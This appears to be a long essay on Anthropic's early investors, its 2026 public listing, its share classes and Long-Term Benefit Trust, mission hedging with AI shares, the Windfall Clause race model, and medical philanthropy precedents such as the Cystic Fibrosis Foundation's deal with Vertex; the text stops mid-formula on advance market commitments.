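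Anthropic is now racing its rivals, whatever its founders intended in 2021. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by 2026 the company had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Thezvi also concludes from the filing that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

The early investors are responsible for this only if Anthropic would have grown more slowly without them. The two rounds raised $704 million, which is about half of the $1.45 billion Anthropic had raised by mid-2023, but only half of one percent of the $141 billion it had raised by June 2026. The later investors, however, bought into a company already built with the early money.

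Tallinn has defended his investment in a public exchange with critics. He thinks well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the beginning, perhaps at a higher valuation. In his view, the founders chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He also pointed out that he gives away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

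The funding history is inconclusive about whether Tallinn is right. No venture capital firm led an Anthropic round until Spark Capital did in 2023, when several others were more interested in OpenAI, and the investment firm Iconiq turned Anthropic down before later investing billions. This suggests that money was harder to find than Tallinn remembers. But if the founders were avoiding venture capitalists, as he says, the absence of such firms from the early rounds is only weak evidence that they were unwilling to invest.

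If he is right, Anthropic would have raised almost as much without him, so his money can't have done much to speed up AI or fund extra safety research. The main benefit would then be that Tallinn and Moskovitz, rather than a venture fund, held the first-round shares and the rights that came with them, including the director's seat. There is no public record of those rights changing a decision.

Tallinn also had doubts. He spoke to two prominent critics of AI development before he invested, and he hesitated because buying shares would signal approval. He admits he doesn't know whether the safety work he paid for has made up for the extra competition. He also accepts the criticism that investors should consider what happens if everyone in a similar position does the same. Still, a world in which he had declined to invest does not seem obviously better to him.

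Another person invited to invest declined. He did not want to endorse Anthropic's plans or help with work that he thought increased the danger, and he expected that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. If venture capitalists would have supplied the money anyway, as Tallinn argues, his refusal would not have slowed Anthropic down, but it would have left him freer to criticise the company. Some critics wanted the AI safety community to jointly oppose the founding of another such company. They think a joint refusal would have made it harder for Anthropic to hire, and Tallinn concedes that having investors like him may have helped with early recruiting.

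### Promises kept and loosened

Early supporters could reasonably have hoped that Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous, and its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* came close to promising this. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. thezvi finds the same position in the October filing: Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

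That may well be sensible. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that companies without a special mission can probably raise more money and hire away engineers, so a developer that pauses alone may lose its place. But the same argument would have applied in 2021, when supporters said a careful company at the frontier would behave differently from the rest.

Anthropic has since held back a model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Only the company that built the model could have given defenders this warning. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. But such a jump is also what critics mean by speeding up the race.

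Some of the people most worried about safety have since given up on the strategy. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter "AISN #81". In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". His advice challenges Anthropic's founding theory, which depends on safety-minded people joining.

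Coxon is one of about 5,300 employees, and one resignation cannot show whether Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. Hubinger, who now leads its alignment science, has stayed, although he personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. He judges current models to be low-risk. So people at Anthropic can take the danger seriously and still disagree about whether working there reduces it.

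### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* to protect its mission without relying on its investors or the good intentions of its managers. The trust's five trustees own no stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which it cannot sell and which pays nothing.

Anthropic's board and some other people connected with the company chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, and Anthropic's executives have no veto. One of the original five was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as of October 2026:

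- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original member left
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of the trust's four members became known through technical AI safety work, and the fifth seat was empty. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not like an AI safety body. Its members may be better than alignment researchers at choosing directors and standing up to a chief executive, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

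#### Which directors it chooses

On paper, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though it chooses only three of them alone. It nominates the fourth but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control the committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to fill this committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

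Suppose the board has to decide whether to delay a model for safety tests. If the trust's three directors want the delay and the three elected by shareholders do not, a director acceptable to both sides has the deciding vote. The trust therefore has a strong position but cannot count on a majority against the founders.

An empty board seat weakens the trust further. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority, well before the promised deadline of September 2027, as the business ethicist Kingston notes. That majority lasted about a month, because one of those directors, Jay Kreps, left in May. The trust had still not replaced him five months later, according to loops' *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan)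 and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, so it has to choose directors who are willing to. It also gets advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can block a release directly.

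The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had 9,410 shares before the November sale. A donor-advised fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any profit on the fund's shares would go to charity, but a fall in the share price would still leave less money for causes he cares about.

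#### How its powers can change

Critics have long worried about how easily shareholders could get rid of the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had published too little to show that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026.

Part of the gain was some power over changes to the rules for the trust's shares. Under a 2024 charter, discussed in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, there were two ways to change those rules. One needed the support of the founders, half of the first-round shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The other needed 85% of all votes. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the other first-round investors could block the first route if enough of them agreed. They could block the second on their own only if they still had more than 15% of the votes,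 which new share issues had made less and less likely.

Under the new rules, all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over safety, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control.

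This protects the trust well against outside investors, who cannot act against it without the founders. Fortune (2026) described an earlier arrangement in which a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Any one founder can also save the trust by refusing to join the other six. But the seven have worked together for years, and each owns shares worth more than $20 billion. If a safety decision threatened the company's survival, they might well all take the same side.

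Anthropic's employees also have money at stake, with shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million per employee. Employees other than the founders can vote on a few special matters through a separate class of shares, Class E. thezvi notes that these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity. This gives more influence to employees who have given up some of their own wealth, though they may still want a high share price so that the charities receive more.

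### Who controls Anthropic after the share sale

In October 2026 Anthropic published the terms on which it would sell shares to the public. The company has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", in the words of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
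| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on most matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares. Combined with the Class F vote, these shares give the founders about 61% of the total. That is close to Mark Zuckerberg's share at Meta, although no single founder has as much power as he does.

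Selling or giving away ordinary shares will do little to change this. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, but they keep the Class F vote however much they give away. Donors may also keep the votes on the shares they donate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has permanent rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds.

The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors that the trust does not choose. But the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of those directors each year. The trust would keep its own share and probably become the most powerful body in the company.

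When Anthropic sold shares in November, it raised more money than its early investors could have expected and gave the buyers almost no control. Amazon now owns about 14.7% of the company and Alphabet, Google's parent, about 13.7%, but their Class N shares do not let them vote on ordinary matters. This is an achievement for a company that wanted to stay independent, particularly since Google also competes with it. The arrangement leaves seven people in charge of Anthropic, subject to whatever limits the trust can impose on them.

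### What investors can still do

Tallinn and the other first-round investors no longer elect a director. Under the current rules, as NPR describes them, they also have no separate say over the trust. Each of their ordinary shares carries one vote, the same as anyone else's. Any influence they have comes from personal relationships and the founders' respect for their views. Outsiders cannot measure that influence, and it does not require owning shares.

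A charity that buys shares now gets even less influence. Anthropic warns in the filing that holders of Class A shares generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A shares. A shareholder can also vote against dissolving the trust if that ever comes to a vote.

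Selling the shares would put little pressure on the company for now. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the sale added tens of billions more. A low share price would matter more, because its staff hold so much stock and the company would find it harder to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

The stock market listing made it much cheaper to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the 2% of shares required to sue would have cost about $19 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, the threshold is $2 million of shares, which a charity could have met with about 24,100 shares at the November offer price.

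Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. If its directors released a risky model after considering the dangers and concluding that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, a court would probably accept their decision. A lawsuit would have a better chance if the directors had never considered the dangers.

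## Should AI safety donors hold AI shares to pay for their work?

Anthropic's first investors have little power over the company now, but they made a lot of money. A donor might buy AI shares just to make money and spend the proceeds on safety grants. AI shares should rise most if AI advances quickly, which may also be when safety work most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this strategy *mission hedging*.

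### The argument for owning what you oppose

Foundations usually either sell shares in companies whose business works against their mission, or ignore the conflict and look for the best return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) argues that some foundations should instead hold more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, could buy extra tobacco stock. It would then have more money if people smoke more and there is more for it to do, and less money if they smoke less and it doesn't need as much.

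In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first chooses its investments. Then something happens that changes both the amount of harm and the value of the shares, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Moving a dollar from an index fund, which owns a small part of every large company, into the objectionable company changes the expected good by

E[M] × E[D] + Cov(M, D)

Here *M* is the good that one more dollar does, and *D* is how much more the company's shares pay than the fund. *E* is the average over all possible outcomes. The covariance, *Cov*, is positive if *M* and *D* tend to be high together. The first term depends on how much the shares earn, and the second depends on whether they earn it when money is most useful.

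The second term favours the hedge only if money does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. Each further bit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat. Or the remedy may solve a fixed proportion of the problem. For example, a campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

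### An example with AI shares

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar of safety spending does three times as much good if progress is fast.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by a safety dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Payout per dollar in an AI share | $2 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| Payout per dollar in an index fund | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Good done by the AI share | 6 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
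| Good done by the index fund | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

Both investments pay $1.25 on average, so the first term of Roth Tran's formula is zero. The AI share still does 0.75 units more good, all of it from the covariance. It would do more good even if it paid up to 23% less in both cases.

Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging investing in evil* gives a similar example for climate change and suggests that the strategy may work best for AI. A $1 million endowment in fossil fuel stock earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. The fossil fuel stock earns 30% less on average. But if a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming, as Hillebrandt assumes, the stock does 11% more good.

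These examples hold even if AI and oil shares are fairly priced. Believing that the stock market undervalues AI is a separate reason to buy, and it applies equally to someone saving for a house. The huge gains of Anthropic's early investors show that AI shares were once cheap, but not that the gains were more useful because of when they came.

Comparing AI shares with an index fund may also make the shares look too good. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares them with the portfolio that offers the best return for its risk, scaled up with borrowed money. Under most of the assumptions it tests, putting a little more money into AI shares did less good than putting it into that portfolio. AI shares looked better if they were especially volatile and moved closely with AI progress, and if the other portfolio's returns were modest.

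### Would the money come in time to be useful?

The example depends most on the assumption that a safety dollar does more good in the fast case. If a dollar does *m* units of good in that case instead of 3, the AI share produces *m* + 0.25 units and the index fund produces 0.625*m* + 0.625. The AI share does more good only if *m* is above 1, meaning that a dollar is more useful when AI advances quickly than when it advances slowly.

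Some people doubt this because fast progress might leave too little time for research, or frighten governments into spending so much that private money hardly matters. Hillebrandt accepts that the shares could keep rising after it is too late to do anything about the problem. In the worst case, nobody would be left to spend the money. But advanced AI could also do much of the safety research itself, and then each dollar might buy far more research than it does today.

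Even useful money can arrive late. Let *s* be the fraction of the AI share's payout in the fast case that the donor can spend in time. The share then beats the index fund if

3s + 0.25 > 2.5, or s > 0.75

So the donor has to be able to spend more than three quarters of the money before it is too late, which is hard to do with shares in an unlisted company. Jaan Tallinn, who describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, has said that his giving is limited because so much of his wealth is hard to sell. He concedes that the policy doesn't work well if advanced AI arrives very soon.

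The condition is easier to meet if the delay comes from a shortage of good projects, since that would also delay spending from the index fund. If the donor can spend only a fraction *s* of either payout, the AI share is the better choice as long as *s* is above one third. A donor who wants a hedge should therefore prefer listed shares, or at least sell some unlisted ones whenever the company allows it.

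AI shares might also fall when safety money is most needed. One reader of Hillebrandt's essay pointed out that an alarming accident or a strict new law could hurt the whole industry. Hillebrandt replied that deaths involving self-driving cars had not put investors off, and that a hedger should own shares in several companies. This helps if one company has a scandal, but not if a government restricts them all. In the example, the AI share would lose its advantage if such a crash wiped it out in one fast case out of four and nothing else changed.

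### What if the shares collapse?

In the example, every safety dollar is equally useful. In practice, donors fund the best projects first, so later dollars do less good. If doubling the money multiplies the good done by only the square root of two (an increase of about 41%), the AI share's lead over the index fund shrinks from 30% to about 11%.

Volatile shares also compound more slowly. Over many years, an investment's typical growth rate is roughly its average yearly return minus half its variance. If an ordinary portfolio typically grows by 5% a year with a standard deviation of 15%, AI shares with the same average return but a standard deviation of 30% would typically grow by only 1.6% a year. After 20 years, a dollar would typically have become $2.65 in the ordinary portfolio and $1.38 in AI shares. The average returns can still be equal because a few lucky holders of AI shares would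 do far better. Hillebrandt adds that a donor who might later switch to another cause has little reason to accept this risk.

Concentration can hurt charities as well as donors. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants to nonprofits connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. When his crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants they had counted on, and some grants were clawed back, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

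FTX's stake in Anthropic was an excellent AI hedge, but FTX went bankrupt and the money from selling the stake went to its creditors. A hedge can pay for safety work only if the donor stays solvent.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that Anthropic money is safer in one respect, because charities would not have to return gifts from honestly earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. They would still lose any later grants they were expecting. The director of an animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

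### Does buying the shares help the companies?

Hillebrandt warns that hedging backfires if the investment helps the company do harm. A hedger therefore wants an investment that makes no difference to the company, unlike an investor who is trying to change it. Listed shares suit a hedger because the money goes to the previous owner, but seed funding doesn't because the start-up might not exist without it. If Tallinn is right that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, his investment worked better as a hedge than as a way to influence the company.

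Owning shares may also look like approval, which was Tallinn's worry about Anthropic. Buying $50,000 of Alphabet stock through a broker signals very little approval, but a foundation with $500 million of it risks more harm to its reputation, since US private foundations have to publish their investments. A fuller version of Roth Tran's model includes the possibility that donors give less to a foundation with objectionable holdings. Shares may also bias their owner's judgement of the company, which matters most for a funder that pays for independent tests of the company's models.

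### How much money Anthropic's shares could provide

Anthropic's founders and staff are already in a mission hedger's position, because most of their wealth is in one AI company. The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, judging by the list in Financial Express, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press values the pledge at $112 billion at the November offer price of $83 a share.

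Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. It adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the staff take part.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a third source, the Public Benefit Fund, which gets 5% of the company's shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. According to UA.News, the first such rise would come at about $124.50 a share. If the board then added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of the company, and its holding would be worth about $148 billion,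 up from $71 billion. Such additions, if the board makes them, would make the fund a stronger hedge than the shares alone.

The table puts all the shares at the offer price. The figure for staff pledges scales down TechCrunch's estimate, which used a higher price.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | What is firm | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Apparently nothing in law | When they give, and to what |
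| Staff pledges | About $20 billion | At least some pledges are legally binding | Which charities benefit, and when |
| Company match | About $46 billion | Anthropic has set aside over 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September | Depends on staff keeping their pledges |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $71 billion | The fund has 5% of the shares, and Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political giving | How the fund chooses recipients, and whether it grows |

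If none of these overlap, they total about $250 billion. Much of it could take years to reach a working charity. Staff can put shares into donor-advised funds, which makes the gift irrevocable but sets no deadline for passing the money on.

The Public Benefit Fund is the least independent of the four because Anthropic owns it outright. The company's board can decide what to support, and no law requires the fund to spend a minimum each year. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News in October that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". None of the fund has to go to AI safety. Anthropic's examples were large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI.

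### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed making such promises binding through a *Windfall Clause*, a contract in which AI developers agree to give away much of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Signing early would cost little, because each company would think such profits unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

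Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether it would also make companies more careful. In their model, companies race to build a transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. The number *e* measures how much a company minds losing to a rival: at 0 it is as happy as if it had won, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a disaster. If the companies know each other's strength, the winner chooses

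safety = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

where the lead is its advantage in capability over the next company.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose the companies have agreed that the winner gives away a fraction *g* of its profits. Let *d* measure how much they dislike giving the money away, on the same scale as *e*. The clause replaces *e* with

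e × (1 − g) / (1 − g × d)

If *g* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.25, this comes to 0.125. That is less than the lead, so the winner chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 even though it gives away most of its profits, because it no longer risks losing everything. The loser gains too, since it values the donations and avoids the disaster.

More generally, Bova and colleagues find that in a typical race between two companies, both would agree to give away all their windfall profits if *d* is no higher than about 0.4. They become more willing to agree as the race becomes more dangerous. Once the companies learn who is ahead, the leader usually still prefers the clause to no clause, although it would like to give away less.

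Smaller promises reduce the risk much less. If both companies gave away a fifth of their profits, close to the share of its stock that Anthropic says it will devote to public purposes, the chance of disaster in the example would fall only from 60% to about 53%. That reduction requires both companies to sign, whereas Anthropic's promises do not depend on what OpenAI does. Anthropic's promises also make racing less attractive only to people who would be glad to see the money go to its chosen causes.

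The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI made a similar promise by capping its investors' profits, but it removed the cap when it restructured, long before profits came near the limit.

### Can the field spend this much well?

Even a small part of Anthropic's wealth would transform AI safety. If the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year and a quarter of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2.8 billion a year, on top of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026. At Coefficient Giving's rate of roughly $6 million per employee, distributing the extra money would take more than 450 people.

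Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The historian Benjamin Soskis knows of few technology executives who have given away most of their fortunes. Others expect this generation to be quicker. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy manages donor-advised funds for Anthropic staff, says people who work in AI can already see its effects and are giving now.

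How hard it is to spend much more money depends on the cause. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been securing a supply of mobile phones so that it can pay many more people. AI safety has no project that can grow so simply, because its research depends on a small number of trained people whom AI companies also want to hire. Donors could spend some of the money on training programmes and computing power, but new researchers take years to train.

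Transformer, which is mostly funded by Coefficient Giving, also reports a worry about groupthink. Many Anthropic employees know one another and the people who run safety nonprofits, so they may all fund the same ideas. Critics expect them to avoid funding groups that want to stop or slow the industry. Having more donors would not correct for this if they all relied on the same few advisers.

The expected Anthropic donations may be a reason for people with modest savings to give sooner. Kaufman reasons that a dollar does more good before those donations arrive than after, when charities will have less trouble filling their budgets. In the worked example, giving today is better than holding the AI share if a dollar now does more than 3.25 units of good.

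For donors who prefer to wait, the choice also depends on what other donors own. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff will have the most to give when AI shares are high, so an extra dollar may then do less good than the example assumes. If a dollar did only 0.8 units of good in the fast case, the index fund would beat the AI share by 1.125 to 1.05. If AI shares crashed, many safety groups would lose their main funders at once, and a donor who held other assets could keep the best of them open.

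## What happened when charities invested in medicines or owned companies?

AI safety donors have been investing for only about a decade, and most of the companies they back are too young to judge. Medical charities have a longer record of paying drug companies to develop treatments and promising to buy products in advance. In Denmark, foundations have owned large companies for generations.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex

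Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that fills the lungs with thick mucus and used to kill most patients young. By the late 1990s researchers knew which gene caused it, but there were too few patients to interest most drug companies. When Robert Beall, who ran the US charity the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, looked for a company to develop a treatment, only two returned his calls, according to the foundation's *Our Venture Philanthropy Model*.

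In May 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation hired Aurora Biosciences, a company that could test many chemicals quickly. It agreed to pay about $30 million over five years, or up to $46.9 million if drugs reached clinical milestones, according to Bioprocess Online's *Aurora Biosciences Receives Funding from the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* (2000). Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the work. The charity paid $150 million in total, according to Scientific American's *Cystic Fibrosis Charity Sells Drug Rights to Pharma for $3.3 Billion*.

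The agreement between the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Aurora Biosciences (2000) gave the charity much more than a grant letter would have:

- The foundation paid for Aurora's research staff every quarter. It paid extra when Aurora reached set milestones, such as finding a compound that worked on the disease's target.
- A joint steering committee approved each year's work plan and decided whether Aurora had reached a milestone.
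- Aurora owned the results, but the foundation received a licence to develop and sell cystic fibrosis drugs based on them, as long as it had made the milestone payments.
- The two sides shared later income from the drugs. Each could have an accountant check the other's records once a year, and an arbitrator would settle disputes.

In 2012 US regulators approved Kalydeco, the first drug to treat the cause of cystic fibrosis and not just its symptoms. It helped only about one patient in twenty-five. A second drug followed in 2015 for about half of patients, and a third in 2019 for about nine in ten. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* suggests that the first two may double some patients' life expectancy.

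The charity also made a great deal of money from its royalties, which ranged from a few percent of sales to a little over ten percent, according to BioCentury's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Royalty Pharma deal* (2014). In November 2014 it sold them to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion. In 2020 it sold a remaining share for $575 million plus a possible $75 million, according to the law firm Mintz, which advised on the sale. Without the possible payment, the two sales brought in about 26 times what the foundation had paid Aurora and Vertex. But the foundation put $450 million into drug companies in total, and nobody knew in 2000 which of them would succeed. The sales returned nearly nine times that larger sum, still far better than most venture funds achieve.

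#### The dispute over the price

Kalydeco could cost up to $373,000 a year, according to Common Dreams' *As Health Nonprofit Cashes In, Cystic Fibrosis Drug Remains Unaffordable for Most* (2014). A group of doctors asked Vertex to give patients' health the same weight as profit. The foundation did not publicly join them, and critics suspected its royalties were the reason. At an 8% royalty, it would have received about $30,000 a year for each patient paying full price, so halving the price would have cost it about $15,000 a year per patient.

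The foundation also had a legitimate reason to avoid a public fight: it needed Vertex to keep working on drugs for the patients Kalydeco didn't help. Outsiders couldn't tell which reason mattered more. Selling the royalties removed most of the conflict, but by then the expected high prices had raised what Royalty Pharma was willing to pay.

In *Stop Subsidizing Big Pharma*, Hinkes-Jones objects more broadly that this kind of philanthropy privatises science. He has a point about ownership, since a company ended up with the rights to discoveries that donors had paid for. But only two companies were willing to talk, so without the charity's money the drug would probably have come later or not at all. A better criticism is that a charity that wants an affordable product should get a promise about the price before paying.

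#### Could AI safety donors copy it?

The investment worked because the charity had an enforceable contract and could measure how well the product worked. Its financial rights survived Aurora's sale to Vertex, whereas Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI depended on who held a board seat. AI safety donors could write similar contracts, with milestones, licences and a share of later income.

AI safety funders would find it harder to define the product. In *Are risks worth the rewards when nonprofits act like venture capitalists?*, DeGennaro, whom other nonprofits ask for advice, points out that the foundation invested only after researchers had found the gene. He thinks the approach is probably wrong for anyone who still has to "solve a science problem". Doctors can measure whether a patient breathes better, but nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI model is hiding its aims.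 The approach is much better suited to tools for proving that code is correct, because a computer can check the proof.

### How the Gates Foundation lowered a price by making a promise

The Gates Foundation sometimes changes a market by offering a manufacturer a *volume guarantee*, a promise that buyers will order a minimum quantity at a reduced price. The foundation pays only if buyers order less than the minimum, and then only for the shortfall.

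Its best-known guarantees cover contraceptive implants, small rods inserted under the skin of the arm to prevent pregnancy for several years. In 2012 they cost about $18 each. Aid agencies' budgets were unpredictable, so Bayer and Merck, the main manufacturers, had little reason to expand production. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Guaranteed Impact* reports that Bayer cut its price to $8.50 in January 2013 in return for guaranteed orders of at least 27 million implants over six years, and that Merck agreed to a similar cut in May. The Gates Foundation provided $120 million of the $340 million in guarantees, and Norway, Sweden and another foundation provided the rest.

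If buyers had wanted only 20 million of Bayer's implants, the guarantors would have owed about $60 million for the other 7 million. But yearly demand for implants from all manufacturers rose from 4.7 million in 2012 to more than 10 million in 2015. Poor countries received over 42 million in the first five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Empowering women and strengthening families*. The two guarantees together covered about 40 million, so the funders probably paid nothing except for staff time, though they did take on risk.

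The foundation estimates that buyers saved nearly $500 million, apparently assuming that the old price would otherwise have lasted. But a cheaper Chinese implant was also on its way, and FHI 360, a nonprofit that worked on it, credits it with bringing price competition to the market. Some of the savings might therefore have come anyway, though probably later.

When demand began to outgrow supply again, the Gates Foundation was reluctant to offer another guarantee. It feared that manufacturers would start asking for guarantees to do things they would have done anyway. The Chinese company asked for a guarantee and didn't get one, but received technical help to meet international quality standards.

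Contraceptive implants suited a guarantee because they were a mature product with committed buyers. The agencies behind the plan supplied most of the donor money for contraceptives worldwide, and the technology had changed little in 30 years. AI safety has few products like this. A charity could guarantee a minimum number of orders for independent model tests, which would let a testing company hire staff in advance. But tests that are useful this year may be useless in two years. The charity might also be the only buyer of tests for catastrophic risks, in which case it would have to keep paying for them because there would be no large market to take over.

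### A Gates investment that disappointed

The Gates Foundation also buys shares, mostly as program-related investments. In 2015 it put $52 million into CureVac, a German company working on vaccines made from messenger RNA, which causes the body's cells to make part of a virus. In return, CureVac promised to work on diseases of poor countries and make the resulting products affordable there. If it broke these promises, the foundation could demand that CureVac buy back the foundation's shares or find another buyer for them.

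CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective in its main trial in 2021, far below the vaccines from Moderna and from BioNTech and Pfizer, which also used messenger RNA. CureVac withdrew it from European review. The Gates Foundation had also invested $55 million in BioNTech in 2019, a few months before the pandemic. A donor who can't tell which company will succeed has a good reason to invest in several.

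The right to make a company buy back its shares would be useful in AI safety. An investor in an interpretability start-up could require it to keep publishing certain safety results, and to buy back the investor's shares if it stopped. The threat would work on a company with plenty of cash or with investors who want to avoid a public dispute, but it would be nearly useless against a start-up that had already spent the money.

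### A $1.5 billion promise for vaccines

An *advance market commitment* is a promise to pay extra for a future product if it meets a written standard. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, governments can press it for a price that barely covers the running costs. The company expects this, so it builds a small factory or none. Donors can prevent that by promising, before the company builds, to pay extra for the vaccine.

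In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain how manufacturers earned the money. A company that agreed to supply *X* million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, received

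subsidy = (X / 200) × $1.5 billion

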